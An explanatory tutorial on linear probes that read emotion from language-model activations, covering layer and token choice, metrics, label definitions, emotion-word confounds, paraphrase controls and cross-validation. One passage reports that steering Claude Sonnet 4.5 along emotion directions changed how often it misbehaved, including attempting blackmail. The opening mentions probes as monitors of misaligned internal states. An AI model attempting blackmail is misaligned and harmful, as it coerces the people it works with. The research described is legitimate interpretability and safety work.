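# Linear Probes for Emotion in Language Models: Choosing the Layer and Token Position, and Testing Against Paraphrase

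## What an emotion probe reads and what its accuracy means

An emotion probe is a small classifier that predicts which emotion a text conveys, using only activations, the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. The affect label it predicts can be a category such as anger, or a score for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) or arousal (how activated or calm it is). The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained. Researchers use such probes to find where a model represents information about emotion. Some also hope to use them for monitoring. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) suggest that watching emotion representations could give early warning of misaligned states inside a model.

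Papers usually report one main number for a probe, such as 63.6% accuracy. To judge that number, readers need to know something about how the probe was built.

### From a sentence to 3,072 numbers

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention unit, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward unit, which works on each token's vector separately. Both units add their output to the vector that is already there. For one token, in a simplified form of the notation that Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, use:

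hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the token's vector after layer l, aₗ is the attention output, and mₗ is the feed-forward output. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most emotion probes read from it.

The sentence "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball." is labelled "angry" in EmpatheticDialogues, a crowdsourced collection of conversations about emotional situations. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran sentences like this one through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 28 layers. A probe can read the model's residual stream at 29 levels, counting the initial token vectors, and each token has a vector of 3,072 numbers at each level. If the eight words and the full stop make nine tokens, the model produces about 800,000 residual-stream numbers for this sentence.

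The probe gets far fewer numbers than the model produces. Bollepally and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens at each layer, leaving out the marker that opens every text. At layer 11, this reduces the text about the broken window to a single list of 3,072 numbers. Using only the full stop's vector, or using layer 25, would have given the probe a different list from the same run.

### The probe

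A linear probe computes weighted sums of those numbers and nothing else. With x for the input vector and one score per emotion:

scores = Wᵀx + b

The matrix W holds a weight for every combination of input number and emotion, and b holds one constant per emotion. Bollepally and colleagues used ten emotions, so their probe had 30,720 weights and ten constants. The probe predicts the emotion with the highest score. During training, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the fitting procedure adjusts W and b to give the correct labels high probabilities on the training texts. For a numerical label such as valence, one set of weights is enough: predicted valence = w·x + b.

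A simpler method uses a difference-of-means direction, which needs no fitting. This direction is the average vector of all the angry texts minus the average over all classes. A new text's anger score is the length of its vector along that direction. With either method, the probe for one emotion is a direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

### Chance, accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe labels correctly. Bollepally and colleagues trained a probe on 320 texts for each of ten emotions and tested it on another 80 for each. It labeled 63.6% of the test texts correctly, or about 509 of 800. Guessing among ten equally common emotions gets 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%. An accuracy of 63.6% would be poor with only two choices, because guessing would get 50%.

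Average accuracy over ten emotions also hides how much easier some emotions are to tell apart than others. When Bollepally and colleagues fitted separate probes for pairs of emotions, the probe for "lonely" against "furious" was right 98.8% of the time, but the probe for "afraid" against "terrified" was right only 60.3% of the time. A study of very different emotions will therefore report higher accuracy than a study of similar ones, even with the same model and method.

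Accuracy misleads more badly when the classes differ in size. Suppose that 10 of 100 texts are angry. A "probe" that answers "not angry" every time is right on 90 of them. Compare it with a probe that finds 8 of the 10 angry texts and raises 12 false alarms:

| | Always "not angry" | Working probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Recall (angry texts found) | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Precision ("angry" answers that are right) | no such answers | 8 of 20 |
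| F1 for "angry" | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 for "not angry" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Bollepally and colleagues' data are balanced, so this equal weighting hardly matters for their macro-F1 of 0.635.

AUROC measures how well the probe's raw scores rank texts, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off for calling a text "angry", so a probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. AUROC is the probability that a random angry text scores above a random other text, with 0.5 as chance. Suppose two angry texts score 2.1 and 0.4, and three others score 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The angry text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a cut-off of zero, however, the probe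 labels four of the five texts angry, and its accuracy is only 60%.

### Concepts as directions

A weighted sum can only succeed if the model arranges its information suitably. According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks do so by representing features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the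 dataset.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how its labels are defined. In one surveyed case, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels for pieces were "black" and "white", but 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A low score for one set of emotion labels could likewise mean that the labels don't match the distinctions the model makes.

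*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the practice of fitting one linear classifier to each layer, using image models. As Alain and Bengio point out, a layer as a whole cannot add information about the input, because it has only the previous layer to work from. (A single token's vector can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.) Whatever a probe finds at layer 11 was therefore already in the raw text, and the layers only changed how easily a linear classifier can extract it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. But a good probe score need not reflect anything the model has learned. When Alain and Bengio probed a handwritten-digit classifier before training, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

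In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte of some 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 units followed sentiment so closely that a threshold on it classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match.

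In transformers, the same information turned out to lie along a direction spread over many units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used five methods to find this direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models, from a toy set of film-review sentences. The five directions largely agreed, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical), while their similarity to a random direction was below 0.03. Deleting the direction reduced above-chance accuracy on a standard film-review task by 76%. A later paper, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), starts from the concern that a single direction may not capture all of sentiment.

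From 2025 on, researchers moved from probing for positive and negative sentiment to probing for named emotions. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) came with a corpus of 400,000 utterances for layer-by-layer probing, and *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reported separate clusters for six emotions from layer 9 onwards. Tak and colleagues probed ten open-weight models for 13 emotions. They prompted each model to name the emotion, probed the last token before the answer, and kept only texts that the model labeled correctly. High accuracy in the late layers is unsurprising under those conditions. It is more informative that accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B had stopped rising by layer 10 of 16.

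The largest set of directions comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each emotion. They then added these directions to the model's activations as it ran, which is called steering. This changed the model's stated preferences and how often it misbehaved, for example by attempting blackmail. Steering results like these are much stronger evidence than a probe score, and they support a different claim, that the directions affect the model's behaviour.

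### Four claims that a high score may seem to support

A reader who sees a high accuracy could take it as support for any of these:

1. The affect label can be decoded from the activations.
2. The probe follows the emotion and not the wording.
3. The model uses the probe's direction when it produces its output.
4. The model feels something.

Probe accuracy alone can show only that the label is decodable from the model's activations. A score well above chance on new texts shows this, at least for texts and labels of that kind.

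Whether the probe follows the emotion is much less certain. Bollepally and colleagues also trained a lexical baseline, a classifier that receives only which words occur in a text and no activations. It reached 54.6%, so word occurrence alone is enough for most of the improvement from chance to the probe's 63.6%. The remaining nine points could come from a representation of emotion, but word order or topic might also produce them. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, point out that a probe can score high just by memorising word identities. Removing the emotion words or paraphrasing the texts is a way to test whether the probe relies on specific words.

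A model may also carry information that it does not use. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, reduced each tweet to its scores on eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. A probe using only those scores could tell positive from negative tweets 88.66% of the time in one model and 90.70% in the other. Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion directions from the activations and let the models classify the tweets themselves. This lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions to a matched extent. The eight scores held plenty of information about sentiment, but the models' measured dependence on those directions was small, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

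Probing cannot settle whether the model feels anything. The labels describe a person in the text, such as someone whose window a ball has just broken. Nobody has labels for the model's own feelings, if any, so nobody can train or test a probe for them. Using the model's own reports as labels would not help, because the probe would then predict reports. A probe could also be as accurate on a model that tracks a character's anger only to predict the character's next words as on one that also has feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues, whose evidence goes well beyond probing, state that their findings do not imply subjective experience. They also found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at a given token and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of any character's state, including the AI assistant's.

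### One dataset, several scores

How well a probe decodes emotion depends on choices such as the layer, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, probes for angry against happy scored 56.7% at layer 0 and 76.7% at layer 27. Testing only layer 0 would suggest that the model barely separates the two emotions. For angry against surprise, the best layer was 11, at 92.5%.

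A layer that works in one model may be a bad choice in another. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how well the main axis of variation among emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings. In Gemma-4-E4B, with one set of stories, the correlation reached 0.79 in the first two fifths of the network and fell to near zero by layer 18. In Apertus-8B, it stayed near zero through the first half and passed 0.60 only at layer 21. Someone who used layer 18 for both models would have found almost no sign of valence in either. These figures are correlations, not probe accuracies, so a fitted probe might still succeed at layer 18 by using an axis that accounts for less of the variation.

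The token position is another choice, because the last token, the average over a sentence and the average from the 50th token onwards give the probe different inputs. The split into training and test texts also matters. Bollepally and colleagues chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training texts, where it scored 65.6%, and got 63.6% on held-out texts. With 800 test texts, sampling error alone is about three points either way, so their data give little reason to prefer layer 11 to its neighbours. Paraphrases can distort the measured accuracy more. If a text about a broken window is in the training set and a reworded copy is in the test set, the probe can classify the copy correctly from the mention of the window, and its accuracy will overstate how well it does on new situations.

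## Choosing the texts and the emotion labels

The sentence about the broken window comes from EmpatheticDialogues. According to *BotsTalk* (2022), crowdworkers first picked an emotion word and then described a situation to fit it, so "angry" is the writer's label for their own feeling. Other datasets label a character's feeling or use a stranger's guess about the writer's feeling. A probe trained on one kind of label can look inaccurate on another simply because the labels refer to different people.

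### Whose emotion the label describes

Take the message "My brother is thrilled that he finally sold Dad's old piano." It could carry four different labels:

- The writer is probably sad, or angry with the brother.
- The character in the message, the brother, is thrilled.
- A reader may feel a little pity, or nothing.
- An AI assistant that is about to reply will probably produce something sympathetic, so the emotion most relevant to its next words is something like care.

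The only emotion word is "thrilled", which describes only the brother. On messages like this one, a probe that only detects emotion words would score well against labels of the characters' emotions and badly against labels of the writer's.

The emotion a model represents can also differ from the one the user expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who feels "really great" after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and wants more. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active than for the same message with 1,000 mg, even on the user's own words. That is an error if the label is the user's stated feeling, but correct if the label is what an informed reader would feel. In eight other messages, the "loving" direction became more active just before the assistant's reply, whatever the user had expressed, even when the user complained that the assistant's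 last answer was useless.

It also matters who assigned the label. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, asked raters which emotions the writer of a Reddit comment had expressed, but did not ask the writers themselves. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, collected labels from both writers and readers for their dataset, crowd-enVENT. Writers recalled an event in which they had felt a given emotion, and for 1,200 of the texts, five readers each guessed the emotion. Readers agreed with the writer 50% of the time and with each other 52%. Random guessing among the 13 labels would be right about 8% of the time.

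Raters can agree with each other much more than they agree with the person they are judging. Troiano and colleagues recount an older experiment in which Japanese and American observers judged emotions from pictures of faces. Accuracy was 0.79 and 0.86 when measured against the other observers' judgments, but only 0.57 and 0.62 when measured against what the people in the pictures had felt, with chance at 0.50.

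The 50% figure is also a useful benchmark for probes. If a probe recovers the writers' labels in crowd-enVENT much more often than readers do, it may be using patterns in topic or style that have little to do with emotion. The readers saw the texts with emotion words blanked out, so the comparison is fair only if the probe gets the same blanked texts.

### What each label scheme lets a probe show

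Many studies use psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions as labels: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. With these labels, researchers can use a probe to test whether a model separates one unpleasant feeling from another, but they can learn very little about pleasant feelings because joy is the only clearly pleasant label.

With Ekman's labels, a probe can also beat chance easily by detecting only valence. Suppose the test texts are divided equally among anger, disgust, fear, sadness and joy. Such a probe would label every joyful text correctly and a quarter of the others by chance, so its accuracy would be 40%, twice chance. Reporting accuracy on the four unpleasant emotions alone would expose this.

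Robert Plutchik's scheme has eight primary emotions: Ekman's six, plus anticipation and acceptance. It also grades each emotion by strength, so annoyance, anger and rage form one series. With graded labels, a researcher can check whether texts about rage score higher on an anger direction than texts about annoyance.

GoEmotions has 27 emotions plus "neutral", so its labels are fine-grained enough to test whether a model separates gratitude from relief or pride. Demszky and colleagues also group the 27 into Ekman's six emotions, and again into positive, negative and ambiguous. Their fine-tuned BERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.46 on the full set, 0.64 on the Ekman grouping and 0.69 on the sentiment grouping. The scores rise partly because there are fewer classes to confuse. In the Ekman grouping, "joy" covers every positive emotion, including gratitude and relief, so a "joy" probe trained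 on those labels is a probe for positive sentiment.

Fine-grained labels leave some classes very small. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) used only the GoEmotions training comments with a single label, which left 36,308. Of these, 12,823 were labeled neutral and 39 were labeled grief. A probe that always answered "neutral" would be right 35% of the time. For grief, 39 texts are very few for fitting a direction with thousands of weights.

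Valence and arousal scores suit a regression probe, which can place irritation below rage without a separate class for each. They separate anger from fear poorly, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Appraisal ratings separate the two better. They describe how a person evaluates an event, for example who caused it and how certain its outcome was. In figures from 1985 that Troiano and colleagues reproduce, anger scores −0.29 on uncertainty and fear scores 0.73.

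Each text in crowd-enVENT comes with 21 appraisal ratings by its writer. Troiano and colleagues suggest that valence is roughly pleasantness minus unpleasantness, and that arousal is roughly attention minus the attempt to shut the event out. Researchers can therefore fit probes for emotion categories and for approximate valence and arousal scores on the same texts, which removes one reason the two kinds of probe might give different results.

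### Four sources of text, and what else varies with the label

Probing studies mostly use existing datasets or stories that a language model is prompted to write. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 conversations.

| Source | Text | Where the label comes from | Main things that vary with it |
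|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments of 3–30 tokens | Raters judging the writer | Emotion words, class size |
| crowd-enVENT | Event descriptions, about 20 tokens on average | The emotion the writer had to recall | Topic, length, intensity |
| EmpatheticDialogues | A situation in 1–3 sentences, then 4–8 turns of conversation | The emotion word the speaker picked | Emotion words, topic |
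| Model-written stories | About a paragraph | The emotion named in the prompt | The generator's habits |

The best documented problem is that emotion words can give away the label. Demszky and colleagues measured how strongly each word in GoEmotions is associated with each label, using a z-score where anything above 3 is highly significant. "Thanks" scores 75 for gratitude and "lol" scores 66 for amusement, while the word most strongly associated with grief, "died", scores 6. Their classifier's F1 scores follow the same order, at 0.86 for gratitude, 0.80 for amusement and 0 for grief, which is also the rarest class.

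The raters, too, tended to agree most on emotions with obvious marker words. A common cleaning step keeps only the comments on which raters agree. This probably raises the share of comments that name their emotion, so the cleaned dataset may be worse for testing whether a probe needs the emotion to be named.

Some texts in these datasets, however, contain no emotion word. For example, raters gave the label "disappointment" to a comment about trying to send something to a friend and having it knocked away. In EmpatheticDialogues, whether the text contains an emotion word can depend on which field is used. *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (2021) reprints an example whose situation field begins "I was grateful when my mother visited me", while the speaker's first turn mentions only the birthday and the surprise visit. Using the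 first turn would remove the word "grateful" without any editing.

The label describes the speaker's emotion, but *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020) points out that the listeners were instructed to show empathy. Averaging over the whole conversation would therefore also mix, for example, a furious speaker's turns with a listener's soothing replies.

Topic is harder to remove from a text than single words. When Troiano and colleagues asked for sad events, many writers described losses or illness, and requests for joyful events produced descriptions of births and exams. From the fourth round on, the researchers tried to get more variety, partly by giving writers a list of topics to avoid. Even so, "spider" and "night" are among the most common nouns for fear in the finished dataset, "birthday" for surprise, and "degree" and "award" for pride. A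 probe could therefore label many of these texts correctly by recognising topics such as exams and spiders, without detecting emotion.

Length and intensity also differ between classes. In crowd-enVENT, texts for "no emotion" average 17.2 tokens and those for fear average 22.4. Writers rated the intensity of the experience at 2.1 out of 5 for "no emotion" and 4.5 for fear. A probe trained to separate fear from "no emotion" could get part of its accuracy from either difference. Many "no emotion" texts also describe dramatic events to which the writer had no emotional response. Their label is correct if it records what the writer felt, but wrong if it is meant to record what the text conveys.

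Having a model write the texts solves the topic problem in principle. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for all 171 emotions, so no topic was tied to a single emotion. But the generator may have a fixed way of writing each emotion. If it tends to give every angry character a clenched jaw, a difference-of-means direction for anger will partly represent clenched jaws. When the same model writes and reads the stories, the direction may also capture that model's stereotype of anger better than anger as others write it. Sofroniew and colleagues checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions by hand and still expected some confounds to remain in their directions.

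### AIPsy-Affect: emotion without the emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, argues that the usual datasets cannot show whether a probe detects anger or the word "furious". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote a set of 480 short English texts to separate the two:

- 192 vignettes convey a strong emotion through the situation alone. They cover eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance) in six domains, such as financial betrayal and medical failure, with four vignettes for each combination.
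- 192 neutral texts each match one vignette in characters, setting, approximate length and sentence structure.
- 48 moderate vignettes describe milder versions, in three of the six domains only.
- 48 vivid neutral narratives describe things like a lathe cutting brass, in as much detail as the emotional vignettes but with nothing at stake for anyone.

Every emotion occurs in every domain, so a probe cannot identify rage just by detecting that a text is about money. The vivid narratives can show whether a probe responds to rich description, but not whether it responds to conflict between people, because they contain none.

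In one rage vignette, a father reads the statement for his daughter's college fund. The account is empty, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals over nine months. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the father reads the same kind of statement, but the fund has grown by four percent through six automatic deposits, and he updates a spreadsheet. The two texts have 82 and 81 words.

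No vignette may contain the name of its emotion, a close synonym, a related form such as "furiously", or a phrase like "lost his temper". Keeman checked the texts against lists of emotion words and rewrote the ones that failed. He then ran three existing tools on the finished set: VADER, which uses a word list to score how positive or negative a text is; the NRC lexicon, which links words to Plutchik's eight emotions; and a transformer classifier trained on GoEmotions.

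The classifier named the intended emotion in only 10 of the 192 vignettes (5.2%). On 90 crowd-enVENT texts that contain emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time. Keeman takes this contrast as confirmation that the vignettes' vocabulary does not give away their category.

Missing emotion words may not explain all of this contrast. The crowd-enVENT texts are short first-person reports, while the vignettes are longer third-person stories, so the style also differed. The classifier has seven classes for eight target emotions, so they can't match one to one. The 5.2% result is also below the 14.3% expected from guessing, which suggests a consistent bias. For most of the target emotions, the classifier's probability was concentrated on disgust.

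### What "controlled wording" can mean here

All three tools could still tell vignettes from neutral texts to some degree. Keeman reports a Mann–Whitney U statistic for each comparison. Dividing it by the number of possible pairs, 192 × 192, gives an AUROC (after reversing the direction for VADER, where the vignettes score lower):

| Tool and score | AUROC, vignettes against neutral texts |
|---|---|
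| VADER, overall sentiment | 0.69 |
| NRC lexicon, share of negative words | 0.61 |
| GoEmotions classifier, probability of any emotion | 0.73 |

So a word list with no access to context does almost as well as the transformer at telling which texts are emotional.

To find out why, Keeman examined the 441 strongly positive or negative VADER words in the texts and found that none names an emotion. The frequent ones, such as "block", "wrong", "died" and "approved", describe the situations. VADER also misjudges the emotions themselves, with a median score of −0.45 for amazement and slightly above zero for rage. This is good evidence that emotion names have not leaked into the texts.

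The two halves of a pair still differ in wording. In the college-fund story, withdrawals and a zero balance appear only in the rage version, and growth and deposits only in the neutral one. A probe trained on many such pairs could learn words for loss, death and broken rules, and so separate vignettes from neutral texts without representing anyone's feelings. Keeman's narrower claim, that the presence of emotion keywords is not what separates the two halves, holds up better.

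The AUROC of 0.69 probably understates how well words alone can predict the emotion labels, because VADER's word list was not made for these texts. A lexical baseline trained on some of the pairs and tested on the others would be a harder test. The probes in Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reached an AUROC of 1.000 on an earlier set of 96 vignettes, and a trained baseline would show how much of that performance requires a language model.

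Situational words are how a text conveys emotion without naming it. A story about betrayal has to describe a betrayal. I think this limits any dataset of this kind, because removing every difference in wording would remove the emotion too. But some texts convey different emotions with only small differences in wording. Troiano and colleagues contrast "the tyrant passed away" with "my dog passed away". The event words are identical, but the likely feelings are relief in the first case and sadness in the second. The Tylenol messages differ only in a number. A probe that gets such cases right cannot be relying on words like "died".

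Keeman warns that the loathing vignettes in AIPsy-Affect may be identifiable from dehumanising phrases, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", and that the admiration and amazement vignettes may be more interesting than their neutral versions. One person wrote all the texts. The three checks are automatic, so they cannot show that human readers would name the intended emotion.

### An audit before extracting activations

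Most of these problems are visible in the texts and labels alone, so checking for them costs little. A reasonable order is:

1. Write down whose emotion the label describes and who assigned it, then try the definition on twenty texts. If two people following it disagree about the brother and the piano, it is not yet precise enough.
2. Count the texts in each class and work out the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. Merge or drop classes that are too small, and rename merged classes so that "joy" does not come to mean "anything positive".
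3. Search for emotion names, synonyms and related forms, and record how many texts in each class contain one. Then read a sample as well. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their directions on twelve prompts designed not to name the target emotion, and the one for "guilty" still contains "I feel terrible".
4. List the words most strongly associated with each label, as Demszky and colleagues did. Names of places, relatives or school subjects near the top of the list point to a topic problem.
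5. Compare length, topic, grammatical person and, where ratings exist, intensity across classes. Train a classifier on length alone and a lexical baseline, keeping matched texts together when dividing the data. If either does well, match the classes more closely or keep its score as the figure that the probe has to beat.
6. Blank out the emotion words and ask new readers which emotion the writer or character felt. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019) used this check because asking people for a sad story yields texts that are likely given sadness, which does not guarantee that a reader will infer sadness from the text. Texts that readers cannot place may still be correct records of what the writer felt, so it is better to mark them and report their results separately than to delete them.

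## Fitting the probe and its controls

Running n audited texts through a frozen model gives, at each layer, n vectors of d numbers. Fitting a probe means choosing a weight for each of those d numbers. Several standard methods do this, and they can return quite different directions from the same data.

### Four ways to find a direction

Multiclass logistic regression is the usual choice when the affect labels are categories. With wₖ and bₖ for the weights and constant of emotion k, the softmax probability is

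p(k | x) = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The fitting procedure minimises the average error on the training texts plus a penalty on large weights:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ · penalty(W)

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L2 penalty's pull toward zero weakens as a weight shrinks, so most weights end up small but not zero. The L1 penalty's pull stays constant, which drives many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the dimensions.

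A difference-of-means direction needs no λ. With μₑ as the average vector for emotion e and μ as the average over all emotions, it is simply

dₑ = μₑ − μ

The first principal component of the class averages turns many such directions into one axis. It is the unit vector u that maximises Σₑ (dₑ·u)², the line along which the emotions differ most. The method uses no valence ratings, so any match between the axis and valence has to be checked afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first component explained 26% of the variance among their emotion directions and correlated with human pleasure ratings at r = 0.81. The second explained 15% and correlated with arousal at r = 0.66. Both correlations use the 45 emotions with human ratings. The result depends on the list of emotions. If most were unpleasant, the first component might separate fear from sadness instead.

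For numerical labels such as valence, ridge regression minimises the squared error plus an L2 penalty. If X holds the training vectors as rows and y their valence scores, both centred on zero, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

### Why the directions differ

For example, one of the d numbers might average one standard deviation higher in angry texts than in calm ones, while a second has the same average in both. Within each class, the two might have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the text.

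The difference-of-means direction gives the second number no weight, because its average is the same in both classes. If the values are normally distributed and the classes equally common, this direction labels 69% of texts correctly. The best linear classifier weights the first and second numbers in the ratio 1 to −0.8, which cancels much of the variation due to length and raises accuracy to 80%. The two directions are 39 degrees apart.

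Under these assumptions, the best weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. When the dimensions are uncorrelated and equally variable, Σ⁻¹ doesn't change the direction of the difference of means, so both methods agree. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, also notes that multiplying a difference of means by the inverse covariance produces an established kind of probe direction.

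A large weight therefore does not show where a model represents anger. In the example, the second number contains no information about anger on its own, but it gets almost as much weight as the first.

The inverse covariance is also hard to estimate. With 3,072 dimensions, Σ has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and without a penalty it can't be inverted unless there are more texts than dimensions. Logistic regression never computes Σ, but it has the same shortage of data. The L2 penalty helps by making the fit rely less on correlations between dimensions. With equally common classes, the logistic-regression direction approaches the difference of means as λ grows, so choosing λ is partly a choice between the two methods.

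### Why training accuracy is worthless

A straight line can separate three points in a plane under any assignment of two labels, as long as the points are not all on one line. No straight line can separate the four corners of a square when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. In general, a hyperplane can separate n points in general position in d dimensions under any such labelling if n is at most d + 1.

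A two-class linear probe has d weights and one constant. For n texts, requiring a score of exactly +1 for the angry ones and −1 for the rest gives n linear equations in these d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The same holds for numerical labels, so a regression without a penalty can fit any list of valence scores perfectly.

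A linear probe on a model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,097 parameters, far more than the 192 emotional vignettes in AIPsy-Affect. It can therefore fit any of the roughly 6 × 10⁵⁷ ways to divide those vignettes into two classes. Even if the labels recorded only whether each vignette had an even number of letters, the probe could reach 100% accuracy on the training texts. Adding the 192 matched neutral texts doesn't change this, since 384 is also far below 4,097.

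Having slightly more than d + 1 training texts hardly helps. If two-way labels are assigned at random, a separating direction almost always exists until n gets close to 2(d + 1). With 3,072 dimensions, a study with 3,200 training texts has more than d + 1 (3,073) but far fewer than 2(d + 1) (6,146), so its probe can still fit random labels.

### Scaling, the penalty and nested cross-validation

Only predictions on texts that were not used to fit the probe count as evidence, and fitting includes every step that learns from the data. Scaling is the easiest of these steps to overlook. A penalty treats all weights alike, so it favors a dimension with values in the hundreds over one with values in the tenths, because the larger values need a smaller weight to have the same effect. Researchers therefore usually subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They should compute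 both numbers from the current fold's training texts and use them to scale the held-out texts as well.

Scaling on all the texts at once usually leaks little because it uses no labels, but steps that use labels can leak a great deal. Suppose a researcher gives the 192 vignettes random labels and picks the 20 of 4,096 dimensions that correlate best with those labels before starting cross-validation. If the dimensions are roughly independent, each of the 20 will correlate with the labels at about 0.2 or more by chance. Because the held-out texts were used in the selection, the correlation also holds in them, and the probe will score well above chance even though the labels are random.

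Choosing λ also requires held-out texts. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the training texts into five parts, fits the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The researcher then picks the λ with the best average score. That score is slightly too high because it is the best of several noisy results, so the final estimate has to come from texts that had no influence on λ.

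Nested cross-validation tests the probe on texts that were not used to choose λ, without giving up a fixed test set. An outer loop holds out one fifth of the data, and an inner loop chooses λ by cross-validation on the rest. The researcher refits the probe with that λ, scores the held-out fifth once, and moves on to the next fifth. With five folds in each loop and nine values of λ, this takes 5 × (5 × 9 + 1) = 230 fits per layer. If the researcher also picks the best layer, that choice belongs in the inner loop. Matched or reworded texts have to stay on the same side of every split.

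Nested cross-validation is most worth the extra work when the dataset is small. A single 20% test set from 192 vignettes has 38 texts, so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about seven points. Nested cross-validation tests on all 192, which reduces the standard error to roughly three points. It measures the fitting procedure as a whole, since different outer folds may produce different values of λ. The probe for later use is then refit on all the data.

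### The recipe of Sofroniew and colleagues

The 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from class averages, without any fitted classifier. Sofroniew and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They had the model write 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. That makes 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
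3. They averaged these vectors over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, took the top principal components that together explained 50% of the variance there, and removed these components from every emotion direction.

Step 3 removes whatever the stories share across emotions, including their topics and the fact that they are short third-person fiction. Step 4 is there because the directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. If u₁, …, uₘ are the components from the neutral text, the cleaned direction is

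v = dₑ − Σⱼ (dₑ·uⱼ) uⱼ

Step 4 serves a similar purpose to the inverse covariance. Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions along which texts vary a lot for reasons other than emotion, while step 4 removes the largest of them entirely. If neutral transcripts also vary a little in valence, step 4 may remove some emotional information along with the noise. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it smoothed fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings were the same without it.

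Making a direction this way doesn't produce an accuracy score, so researchers have to choose how to score it. Sofroniew and colleagues checked which passages in a large collection of other documents activated each direction most, and which output words each direction promotes. The "desperate" direction promotes "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate". They also compared 12 directions on 12 prompts that imply an emotion, and the intended emotion's direction usually had the highest similarity.

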